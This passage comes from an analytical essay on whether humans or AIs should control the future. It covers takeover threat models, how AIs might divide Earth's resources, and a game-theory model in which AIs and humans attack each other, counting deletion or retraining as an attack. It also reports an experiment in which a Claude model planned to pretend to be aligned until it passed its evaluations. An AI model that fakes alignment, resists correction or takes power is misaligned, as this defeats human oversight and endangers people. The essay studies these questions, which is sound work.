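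The example is a good reason to want somebody able to stop humans from committing an atrocity, but a power limited to atrocities would be enough for that. Luck's AI would decide for itself when to step in. Unlike a permanent ruler, parents prepare their children to do without them. Many believers take God to be good by definition, but somebody would have to find out whether an AI was good. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

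The domination argument also creates a problem for humanists who want to keep AIs under human command. If the AIs have minds like ours, their human owners dominate them just as a rider dominates a horse. Sparrow recognises a "profound tension" between an AI's freedom and our own. He responds by suggesting that we reconsider developing AI at all, since an AI that is never built cannot be dominated.

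### The loss of almost everything

Many people who study existential risk would call the imagined world a catastrophe even if its inhabitants were free and happy. In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in his 2020 book *The Precipice* to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Under both definitions, an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. Ord's examples include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

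Nesov calls the comfortable version "permanent disempowerment". He thinks a civilisation from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, and he expects AIs to take almost all of them and leave humanity very few. The argument against the minimum is that it allows this outcome.

1. Humanity could one day settle and use a large part of the reachable universe.
2. To lose nearly all of it forever would be an enormous loss, even if everyone alive were comfortable.
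3. The shared minimum allows AIs to take nearly all of it.
4. So the minimum allows an enormous loss.

How much humans would lose depends on how the value of the future is measured. Suppose they kept only the Sun. If the 8.2 billion people alive today divided its output equally, each would have more than two thousand times as much power as all of humanity now uses. If they kept one galaxy of at least 100 billion stars, each person would have about twelve stars. Nobody who wanted to live an ordinary human life would run short. But if the value of the future grows in proportion to the matter and energy people use, humans who kept one galaxy in four billion would lose 99.999999975 per cent of the value they could have had.

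Nesov identifies two groups who would feel this loss themselves. The first is people who want to grow into minds as powerful as the ruling AIs. They could not, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. The second is a civilisation in the very distant future, after the stars have burned out, which would have to shrink or end sooner if it had only a small stock of matter. Both groups would be very unlike us. The continuation clause protects people who want to go on living as humans, and they would lose the least.

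The definitions also give humanists less support than they seem to. Bostrom's includes AIs built on Earth, and Ord explains that "humanity" in his definition includes any new kinds of moral agents we create. If AIs filled four billion galaxies with excellent lives, neither definition would clearly count this as a catastrophe. A humanist who calls it one has to add that good AI lives would not make up for the human lives that never happened. Nesov does this by excluding sufficiently alien AIs from "the future of humanity", unless people within that future would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it.

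Even with that addition, a successionist can ask why humans are entitled to more. Sutton asked Patel how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future. No human has ever visited or worked in another galaxy. A claim by eight billion humans to everything within reach would also break Locke's proviso, because it would leave the AIs nothing.

This is a strong reply once AIs with moral claims exist. Before then, there is nobody to share with, and people who decide not to create a rival take nothing from it. Nesov therefore argues mainly for delay, and suggests that humanity might wait a thousand years before building superintelligence. If the expansion of the universe carries one galaxy out of reach every three years, humanity would lose about 330 galaxies by waiting, less than a ten-millionth of the total. If it hurries, it could lose nearly all the galaxies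 to AIs.

A thousand-year delay would be much worse for people alive now, who might miss cures for their diseases and a far longer life. Nesov thinks this is the main remaining argument for haste, and he is not very sympathetic to it. A seventy-year-old with heart disease could reasonably disagree. She is being asked to give up her own life for galaxies that her descendants might use in a million years, and most people would not think her selfish for refusing.

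### Loyalty to one's own kind

Even if AIs would live at least as well as humans and do more with the galaxies, a humanist can still want a human future out of loyalty, just as people love their families without thinking them the best in the world.

1. People may give special weight to their own children, friends and communities without proving that these are better than anyone else's.
2. Humanity is a group to which people may be loyal in this way.
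3. So humans may choose to keep directing the future, even if AIs would do it better.
4. The shared minimum protects their survival but not this choice.

Laine defends such a view. He holds that people can legitimately go on living and hold power even if someone claims to have proved that a different arrangement would be better. In his view, they can also protect their own part of the universe and have goals without first justifying those goals objectively. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery has also argued against successionism on X and Substack.

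The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of such loyalty in his posthumous 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. In his view, humans matter to humans, and we have to start from there when we decide what is valuable. Caring more about humans is therefore not a mistake about our cosmic importance. Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who come to manage the Earth and decide, for good reasons, that it would be better to remove us. He thought the only question left would then be which side you are on.

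Critics call this speciesism, a term that the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. They object that a racist can also say he prefers his own kind. Williams answered that racists seldom treat skin colour as a reason in itself. They usually invent claims about intelligence or character to support their prejudice, whereas people openly treat someone's being human as a reason to help. That description is accurate, but it doesn't settle much, since a racist who honestly said that colour was reason enough would be no better than the others. Singer pointed out that people also ask which side you are on in wars, and that the answer doesn't show which side is right.

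The charge is fair against only some kinds of loyalty. A woman may leave her house to her daughter even if the neighbour's son would make better use of it, but she may not evict the neighbours to give her daughter a second one. Loyalty can likewise justify people in keeping what they have, governing themselves and declining to build their own successors, but it cannot justify keeping conscious AIs as slaves.

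Loyalty also cannot determine how much of the universe is "ours". AIs could be loyal to their own kind too, and an AI that needed no justification for its goals might claim every galaxy it could reach. Each side would then take as much as it could hold, which is the outcome humans have most reason to fear. Humanists who rely on loyalty still need a rule about where each side's share ends that they would accept if they were the AIs.

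A late essay by G. A. Cohen argues that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something rather better. He was thinking partly of his Oxford college, but humanists could use the same argument to defend humanity. This defence is not speciesist, because an AI civilisation would have the same claim against whatever came after it. But it only gives a reason for humanity to go on existing, which the shared minimum already comes close to securing, and not a reason for humans to stay in charge.

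### What public figures have demanded

Public figures who call for human control ask for much more than the shared minimum. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the two men and Steve Bannon were among those who signed a call for a ban on 22 October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists the signatories' worries, which include economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom, dignity and control, and extinction. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

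The full demand, as Hardin (2026) gives it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is that nobody should develop superintelligence before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, was an early signatory. According to Luck, he had said in 2015 that we would want to be the family pet and have somebody take care of us all the time.

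The ban could end, so not every signatory has to oppose superintelligence in itself. The word "controllably" rules out an AI that simply takes over, but people who could control a superintelligence might still choose to hand it power. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from the poll, because someone can favour both a race and regulation.

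In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that we must preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. They promise that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

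One of their reasons is close to Sparrow's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. In 2023 Sparrow suspected that organisations with funding from the technology industry preferred to discuss whether AI would be friendly because discussing power might raise questions about their own power. OpenAI now discusses the power of AI openly, but it also considers it imperative to keep building smarter systems. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

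The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more absolute demand on the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes his core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants other countries to accept this in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of the compact's four proposed guardrails is that AI must do what people want, and that people must be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. He also said that elected governments should shape AI's future.

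The AIs in the imagined world would break Burnham's principle from the first day, even if they kept the three clauses perfectly. It is less clear how many supporters of human control want it for its own sake. Some want it mainly because they expect uncontrolled AI to kill people. Proof that an AI would always keep the shared minimum would remove their main reason to object, but anyone who agreed with Pettit would object as strongly as before. Altman and Brockman say they want to preserve freedom and agency, and Burnham appeals to democracy as well as danger, so at least in public they want more than safety.

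### Rejecting the minimum or adding to it

Humanists who find the minimum too weak could disagree about whether to sign it. Some would refuse, because by agreeing on how AIs may take over, they would seem to accept that AIs may do so. In the 1860s Henri Dunant proposed volunteer societies to care for wounded soldiers, an idea that led to the Red Cross. Florence Nightingale objected that these societies would relieve governments of their duties and make it easier for them to go to war. Similarly, if people expected to keep their lives and homes under AI rule, they might make less effort to prevent it. Someone who accepts Sparrow's conclusion could reasonably refuse to sign for this reason.

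Other humanists would accept the minimum but ask for more. Those who fear domination would want humans to hold powers of their own, including the power to refuse an AI's decisions. Those concerned about the lost future would want a long delay or a much larger share of the universe. Those moved by loyalty might settle for human control over human affairs or insist that humans keep control of everything.

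The two groups may be closer than they appear, because even most of those who refuse would presumably want AIs to keep the three clauses if they were certain that AIs would take over whatever anyone did. They object to signing while they can still prevent the takeover. Their refusal therefore depends partly on a forecast, and if prevention became hopeless, they would have to recognize this while humans still had something to bargain with.

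Humanists would need the clauses even if they won, because human control does not protect people from other humans. A government whose AIs obeyed every order could still send them to clear the river valley for a data centre. Forty thousand people would lose their homes, even though humans had made every decision.

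## What the minimum would cost those who want succession

Successionists who accept the shared minimum also give something up. The land, sunlight and metal that humans keep could support digital minds instead, and a successionist may believe those minds would have better lives. The usual answer, that the loss is tiny because humans need so little of what AIs could eventually reach, is roughly right about the distant future. It is much less accurate about the first few decades, when AIs and humans would share one planet.

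### Dividing a much larger world

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the possibility that digital minds will have far stronger claims to resources than humans do. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that benefits so much more from every resource than anyone else does that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something similar, which they call a super-beneficiary. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It might also need very little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

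On a simple utilitarian view, humans should then hand over everything and die out once they are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this. They compare three policies.

- (A) Humans get all the resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

Someone who judges policies by total welfare should think C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. An ordinary human might think C is more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be a fortune. Each side gives up little by accepting C and avoids the policy it fears most.

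The first percentage is arithmetic, but the second is a guess about what people want. That guess seems reasonable for somebody who wants a home, a family and good health. A humanist who values every galaxy equally would think C is only a ten-thousandth as good as A.

C also depends on enormous growth. The world produces roughly 110 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year, and 0.01 per cent of that would give each of 8.2 billion people about 1.34 dollars. To pay everyone 12,000 dollars a year from the same share, the economy would have to grow about 9,000-fold, which would take 35 years at 30 per cent annual growth and more than 300 years at 3 per cent.

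In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued that the prospect of such growth should make rivals less greedy. A 2024 essay of the same name explains the reasoning in more detail. It assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose humans and AIs each hold half of today's resources, and the total is about to grow a thousandfold.

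- If the AIs keep to their half, they become 1,000 times richer, which is worth ln 1,000 = 6.9 units.
- If they seize 90 per cent, they become 1,800 times richer, which is worth ln 1,800 = 7.5 units.

Seizing more therefore adds only 0.6 to the 6.9 units the AIs could gain peacefully. If seizing carries more than an 8 per cent risk of a war that leaves them no richer than they are today, they do better by sharing. Without growth, they would still gain 0.6 by seizing more and nothing by sharing.

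This reasoning applies only to a decision made before the growth happens. Once the AIs have their thousandfold gain, going from 50 to 90 per cent is still worth 0.6, and they may be able to get that increase without risking the gain. The essay accepts that a series of small decisions would differ from one large decision made in advance.

The argument is also weaker for people whose values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. Many utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy minds have such values. They would accept a 44 per cent risk of war to get 90 per cent of the resources instead of half. But they should not accept even a one in ten thousand risk of losing everything to get the last 0.01 per cent. A small share for humans is therefore much easier to defend to them than an equal one.

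Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes an even more lopsided bargain that could satisfy both sides, in which people with ordinary values get the Milky Way and utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. According to the essay, such trades offer much smaller gains when both sides have linear values, because each then wants as much as possible of the same thing. Successionists would give up little under the shared minimum, partly because it protects people who want to go on living in one particular place.

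### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance, *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius, so the fraction of the Sun's output that it intercepts is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*²

Earth's radius is 6.4×10⁶ metres and its distance from the Sun is 1.5×10¹¹ metres. Its share of the Sun's light is the radius squared divided by four times the distance squared, which is 4.1×10¹³ divided by 9.0×10²², or about one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun gives off as much energy in a seventieth of a second as Earth receives from it in a year.

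AIs might one day surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm). A successionist who agreed to leave a gap for Earth's light would give up 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's energy. Policy C reserves about 220,000 times as much for humans.

A gap would not be enough to protect the planet, however, because the collectors would get hot and some of the heat they gave off would reach Earth. According to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse*, a complete swarm near Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees and vaporise the oceans. The physicist Ian Marius Peters (2025) found in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that life on Earth could survive only if the collectors extended beyond Earth's orbit. He describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would use 1.3×10²³ kilograms of silicon, capture 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth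 by less than 3 degrees.

Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so a swarm's panels would catch about 4.5 times as much light at Earth's distance from the Sun as they would further out, although they would also run hotter and less efficiently. While AIs were short of material, protecting Earth in this way could reduce the energy they collect by more than three-quarters. The figure of one part in 2.2 billion applies only to AIs that have enough material to catch nearly all the light from further out, or some other way to keep Earth cool.

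Some people want to use the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which could be turned into computers. By leaving it alone, successionists would give up one star out of at least 100 billion in the Milky Way. That loss is still negligible in the long run, but the next star is more than four light-years away, so it would matter a great deal to AIs that wanted to build computers quickly.

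### Why AIs might not pay even a small cost

In 2024 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputed the claim that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared Earth's share of the Sun's output to 77 dollars out of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of a French luxury company, who had about 170 billion dollars. The fractions are the same, yet Arnault will not send 77 dollars to anyone who asks.

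Trade doesn't solve the problem, because AIs could use Earth's sunlight to make things they valued more than anything humans could sell them, just as a solar company could outbid farmers for a field. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect AIs to settle for a little energy, because companies will keep building more ambitious systems as long as those systems earn more money.

This is a convincing objection to the prediction that AIs will spare Earth merely because they would give up little by doing so. Giving up little matters only to someone who already has some reason to spare it. Barnett has such a reason, since he thinks it wrong to make people significantly worse off, but the founding statement of effective accelerationism provides none.

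A reply beneath *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* questions the comparison with Arnault. A billionaire who gave 77 dollars to everyone with an equally good claim would run out of money after 2.2 billion gifts, whereas humanity's claim would be more unusual because no other species had built these AIs. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about AIs that are indifferent to humans, points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and that people spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment and honouring gods in whom they don't believe. This is good evidence that minds with many mixed motives give up small amounts of resources for things they care about only slightly, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI care about humans.

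Even an AI that had this concern might do less than the shared minimum requires. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks three ways of sparing humans by the resources they would take. Keeping the whole Earth liveable would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people's bodies alive in a shelter would take less, and keeping only uploads might take around a trillionth. An AI with a very weak wish to help could therefore boil the oceans and move everyone into a shelter, which would satisfy the no-killing clause but break the no-displacement clause.

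By Yudkowsky's figures, a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and successionists could be tempted to use the rest by keeping humans alive without preserving the planet. A successionist who agrees only to "protect humans", because doing so takes few resources, has a reason to choose whatever protection takes the fewest. An agreement would therefore have to specify that the Earth is protected too.

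### Counting minds that nobody creates

One part in 2.2 billion can also be an enormous amount. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives advanced technology could support. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷, so one star could support 10²⁵ minds at a time.

Earth's share of the sunlight would support 4.5×10¹⁵ of them, or about 550,000 for every human now alive. If each lived for a century, 4.5×10²² could live over a billion years. Rescuing a thousand people from a shipwreck doesn't make it acceptable to leave one more in the water. Similarly, a person who thinks every missing happy life is equally bad will see the reserve as a vast loss, however many lives there are elsewhere.

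One reply extends Finneron-Burns's argument to digital minds. If failing to create someone wrongs nobody, then leaving the sunlight to humans doesn't wrong the digital minds that are never created as a result. Shulman and Bostrom call such views "person-affecting" and warn that, on a strict version, nobody would have a moral reason to limit global warming for future generations. The reply also fails once digital minds exist and need the light. It would therefore be better to reserve Earth's sunlight for humans before then, so that nobody creates minds that depend on it.

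Moral uncertainty provides another reply. A successionist might be 99 per cent sure that only total welfare matters and 1 per cent sure that displacing humanity would be a terrible wrong. There is no agreement on how much weight that 1 per cent should have. If the successionist multiplies the stakes on each view by that view's probability, 10²² lives could outweigh almost anything. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that, under some methods, people should give everything to super-beneficiaries even if they think this is probably wrong. They find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans. If each view had influence in proportion to its probability, like parties in a parliament, 1 per cent would easily be enough to secure half a billionth of the sunlight.

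A successionist who has no such doubts should still care about the risk of losing everything. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, Earth's light is worth less than a one in two billion change in the chance of getting the rest of the Sun's energy. If refusing the minimum raised the chance of a ruinous war by more than that, the successionist would expect to lose more lives than the extra sunlight could support.

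Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* illustrates how both sides of a dispute can gain by avoiding conflict. In its example, animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists want to preserve nature. If each side has an even chance of total victory, worth 100, a fight gives each an expected value of 50. A compromise that respects what each cares about most could give both 60 for certain. Successionists who accepted the minimum would give up far less of what they wanted than the 40 per cent each side gives up in this example.

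But this argument works only if humans can do some damage. The commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. At that point, fear of conflict would give it very little reason to spare Earth. Humans can therefore rely on this argument only while AIs still need their cooperation.

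### Delay where expansion begins

The first AIs' mines, factories and power stations would all be on Earth, so protecting the planet would slow the AIs down just when they were growing fastest. *But why would the AI kill us?* also notes that living matter is fuel. By a figure its author recalls, burning the biosphere would release about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it, and so save roughly ten days of collecting sunlight.

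Redwood Research guesses that keeping humans alive would delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. A month's delay would lose more than 10³⁵, over a trillion times as many as Earth's sunlight could support in a billion years. A successionist who counts possible lives would therefore object far more to the delay than to leaving Earth's sunlight to humans.

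If one galaxy slips out of reach every three years, a month's delay loses a thirty-sixth of a galaxy out of about four billion. By Bostrom's tradeoff between delay and risk, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of total failure by one in twelve billion. A successionist who thought a month too long to delay for the sake of protecting humans would also have to object to almost any safety test.

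The better reason to hurry is still to help people now alive, around five million of whom die every month. But AIs could develop medicine without covering farmland with factories, so an agreement could limit industrial expansion while leaving medical research unrestricted.

Competition between AIs is harder to deal with. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to what AIs can eventually reach in total, but it could determine which AI gets most of it. An AI that held back alone might lose nearly everything to a rival that didn't. The commenter quoted above thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. If a limit applied to every AI, each would lose much less because none would fall behind by obeying it, but someone would have to enforce it.

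### What each guarantee would cost

An agreement could protect humans in several ways, some of which would do much more than others to help Marek, who lost his livelihood to competitors who broke no rule. The table compares four of them.

| Guarantee | Main cost to successionists | Main weakness | Effect on loss of livelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved land and sunlight | Earth's surface and minerals, and some delay | People without land may still have no income | Answers it if every resident may use enough land and equipment |
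| Property that nobody can sell or tax away | Sites that AIs could put to more productive use | Protects only people who own something | Delays it for most people |
| An income tied to total output | A large share of output at first, and a tiny one later | Payments can stop, and new claimants can dilute them | Answers it if the share is large enough |
| Limits on pollution | Industry has to move into space sooner | Does not provide anyone with food or money | Only delays it |

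A reserve would protect people from AI buyers who could outbid them for land. Rents inside it would depend on what humans could pay. But cheap goods from AI factories could still put a baker or a carpenter out of work, and human landlords could still evict them. A right to use land would help them. Divided equally, the Earth's land surface comes to about 1.8 hectares per person, including deserts, mountains and ice, but many people wouldn't know how to live off their plot or want to learn.

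If families held property that nobody could sell or tax away, a rising land tax couldn't drive them out of their homes. Successionists would give up little at first, because humans already own these homes. But as with a trust that keeps land for later generations, owners couldn't raise money on their homes in an emergency. A house doesn't provide food, so a family with only an apartment would still run out of money, though more slowly, while a family with a productive farm might manage indefinitely. The tax exemption would also need an upper limit, or billionaires could shelter whole estates from the taxes that supported everyone else.

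An income tied to total output rises with the wealth that drives up rents. Suppose humans need a fraction *f* of all the land, energy and materials in use, and the owners of these resources receive a share *ρ* of the world's total income. At average prices, humans then need *f* × *ρ* of total income to pay for what they use. Since *ρ* can't be more than 1, a fraction *f* of total income will always be enough.

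Once AIs used the whole of the Sun's output, *f* for Earth's sunlight would be 4.5×10⁻¹⁰, and policy C's 0.01 per cent would cover it 220,000 times over. Humans need a much larger share while everyone is competing for the Earth. If they need a third of its land and resources, and resource owners receive 5 per cent of income, as Trammell estimates they do now, humans need 1.7 per cent of total income for resources alone. If the owners' share approached 100 per cent, humans would need a third of total income. They might need more if the places where they lived were more expensive than average. Paying everyone 12,000 dollars would take about nine-tenths of what the world produces today, but less than a thousandth after Drexler's thousandfold growth. The human share should therefore start high and fall only as the economy grows beyond the Earth.

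The agreement would also have to set that share aside for humans as a group. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an equal income for every person and digital mind would soon be worthless, because software can copy itself quickly. If a million digital minds doubled in number every month, they would outnumber humans in just over a year, and after two years humans would receive about 0.05 per cent of the fund.

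Someone who believes in substrate neutrality may object to keeping digital minds out of the fund. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept a similar rule for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably require parents to set aside enough money for each child first. Anyone who copies a digital mind could face the same requirement, which would not depend on what the mind was made of. Shulman and Bostrom also note that societies willingly support minorities that are expensive to protect, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

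A limit on pollution would have to cap total heat, because growth in energy use can cancel gains in efficiency. Balbi and Lingam calculate that growth of only 1 per cent a year could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years. If every machine gave off a tenth as much heat, growth at that rate would cancel the improvement in 231 years, and growth at 30 per cent would cancel it in nine. A cap at 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, or sixty times present energy use, would also need to include heat from collectors in space.

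The cap would keep Marek's old wheat field cool enough for wheat, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from buying the field. Marek would still need an income or a right to use some of the land. Successionists would have to give up the most for these guarantees in the early decades, when humans would need a large share of all resources. But humans would also start out owning nearly all of those resources, so at first AIs would mostly have to let humans keep what they had.

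## Whether both camps could agree, and who would enforce the terms

Humans could insist on good terms while they still owned most of the world's resources, but AIs that later grew far stronger could probably take whatever humans had kept. The shared minimum would then protect people only if the AIs had some reason to honor it when nobody could make them.

### Principle or truce

The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, distinguished two kinds of agreement between people who disagree deeply. In a modus vivendi, they act like two states with opposed interests that sign a treaty. The negotiators choose terms that neither state would gain by breaking, so both keep them. If circumstances change, either may go back to pursuing its aims at the other's expense. In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same rule for moral reasons of their own. Rawls imagines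 a believer whose faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill, and someone with no complete philosophy who thinks fair cooperation normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it. All three support the same basic liberties for different reasons.

Rawls distinguishes a principled agreement from a truce by asking whether a group would still keep the rule if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, because both thought rulers had a duty to suppress heresy. In 1598 Henry IV of France gave Protestants the right to worship and let them garrison dozens of fortified towns. The crown took away the garrisons in 1629, leaving Protestants without the means to defend that right, but they kept it for another 56 years, until Louis XIV withdrew it in 1685. For most of that time, nobody could easily have told whether the crown tolerated them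 on principle or was only keeping a truce.

The table applies Rawls's test to four positions.

- A liberal successionist thinks AIs may rise by peaceful means, and that humans and AIs alike have rights that nobody may override for the sake of a greater total.
- A value-maximising successionist wants the future that contains the most value, and respects rights as far as they help to produce it.
- A humanist who accepts coexistence wants humans to continue and to govern themselves, but does not mind if AIs control everything else.
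- A humanist who demands control wants humans to keep directing the future as a whole.

| | Liberal successionist | Value-maximising successionist | Humanist who accepts coexistence | Humanist who demands control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-killing clause | Principle | Truce, because a large enough gain could outweigh the deaths | Principle | Principle |
| No-displacement clause | Principle, though perhaps not against a lawful owner | Truce | Principle | Principle |
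| Continuation clause | Principle as a right to be left alone; doubtful as a right to land or income | Truce, and an unwelcome one | Principle | Principle, but not enough |
| Leaving AIs free in return | Principle | Truce, until better AIs come along | Principle, if AIs can be wronged | Truce at most |

The last row is there because the three clauses restrict only AIs and their backers. Humans would presumably have to offer something in return, such as letting AIs own property and pursue their own goals.

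Liberal successionists and humanists who accept coexistence could reach an overlapping consensus on killing and most kinds of displacement. They would still argue about who pays for Ines's hospital. Barnett belongs with the liberals if his rule against making people significantly worse off takes priority over total welfare, and with the maximisers if it doesn't.

Rawls doubted that utilitarians could join a consensus of this kind, because restricting some people's liberties might produce the most welfare. He hoped they might still support basic liberties as a means to the greatest welfare. A value-maximising successionist could likewise support the clauses as a means to the most value, but only while fighting over human land would lose more value than it gained.

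Humanists who demand control over AI would never kill or evict anyone to make way for it. But if humans regained power, these humanists would want to shut the AIs down or take charge of them again. AIs that knew this would have good reason to keep humans from regaining power.

People who accept a truce reluctantly can come to support it on principle. Rawls thought this happened with religious toleration, which people first accepted after the Reformation only because the alternative was endless civil war. Most people's beliefs fit together loosely, so people can come to value a rule for what it does and later adjust their other beliefs to suit it. They also come to trust others who visibly do their part, and that trust grows as cooperation continues to succeed.

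However, this takes generations, and Rawls assumed that no single group could seize the state and impose its own doctrine. AIs might be able to do that within a few years. He also thought that people who see the rule as a mere truce do little harm as long as they are likely to remain a small minority. That assumption is reasonable for a religious sect but not for software, because one AI that sees the clauses as a truce could make a million copies of itself.

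### Promising on behalf of AIs

Suppose the first very capable AIs announce that they accept all three clauses on principle. Rawls's test is how they would behave if they became dominant, and humans could find that out only by letting them become dominant. Until then, even an AI that planned to break the clauses later would have reason to keep them.

Humans could hand over power in stages, starting with decisions they could take back, and stop if the AIs behaved badly. This would expose AIs that were careless or impatient, but not one that was willing to behave well until the final stage. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a version of Claude with a goal its makers did not want. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that an AI can plan to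 wait, but it can't show how often hidden goals arise by accident, since the researchers set out to create such a model.

The other problem is that the AIs that would have to keep the agreement never made it. A successionist who signs today can promise what to argue for, vote for and build, but can't bind future AIs, just as parents can't bind an unborn child by making a promise on the child's behalf. They can only raise the child to respect it. Developers have more influence over an AI than parents have over a child, because they can inspect it, test thousands of copies and retrain it. But they would still need to know that the training had worked, and an AI might later build successors that nobody had trained to keep the agreement.

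In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis described how this lack of trust could lead to war. He expects humanity to split over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. "Cosmists" want to build them and "Terrans" do not. De Garis began writing about the dispute in 1989, and in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) he predicted that it would dominate world politics. He foresees war as the result of reasoning that both sides can work out.

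1. Artilects might come to see humans as pests and wipe them out.
2. Once artilects exist, humans could not defeat them.
3. So Terrans who want to prevent this have to stop the Cosmists before any artilect exists, by killing them if necessary.
4. Cosmists can predict this and will arm themselves.
5. So each side has reason to strike before the other is ready.

De Garis expects billions of deaths, a figure he gets by extending a graph of war deaths since Napoleon to the end of this century. That is a very weak basis for a forecast. The reasoning about striking first is better, because it holds even if neither side is cruel, as long as Terrans think no assurance about artilects could be worth anything.

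Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview in which de Garis expected the Cosmists to escape from an Earth that the Terrans dominated. Their departure might not end the conflict, because an artilect built in the asteroid belt could come back. Terrans who accepted the first two steps would therefore have to stop the ships from leaving. Finney noted that Moravec expected a similar separation to bring only temporary stability.

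The shared minimum also would not forbid the Terrans' plan, which would kill millions of people, because the no-killing clause covers only killing to make way for AI. Successionists could fairly insist that humanists also renounce violence against people who build AIs or who want to become digital minds.

### Making peace pay

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that changing the law could remove the reason to strike first. In their model, humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. A company that deletes or retrains an AI is therefore attacking it, even though the law now lets owners do so whenever they like. The table gives the AIs' payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

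| Before AIs have rights | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

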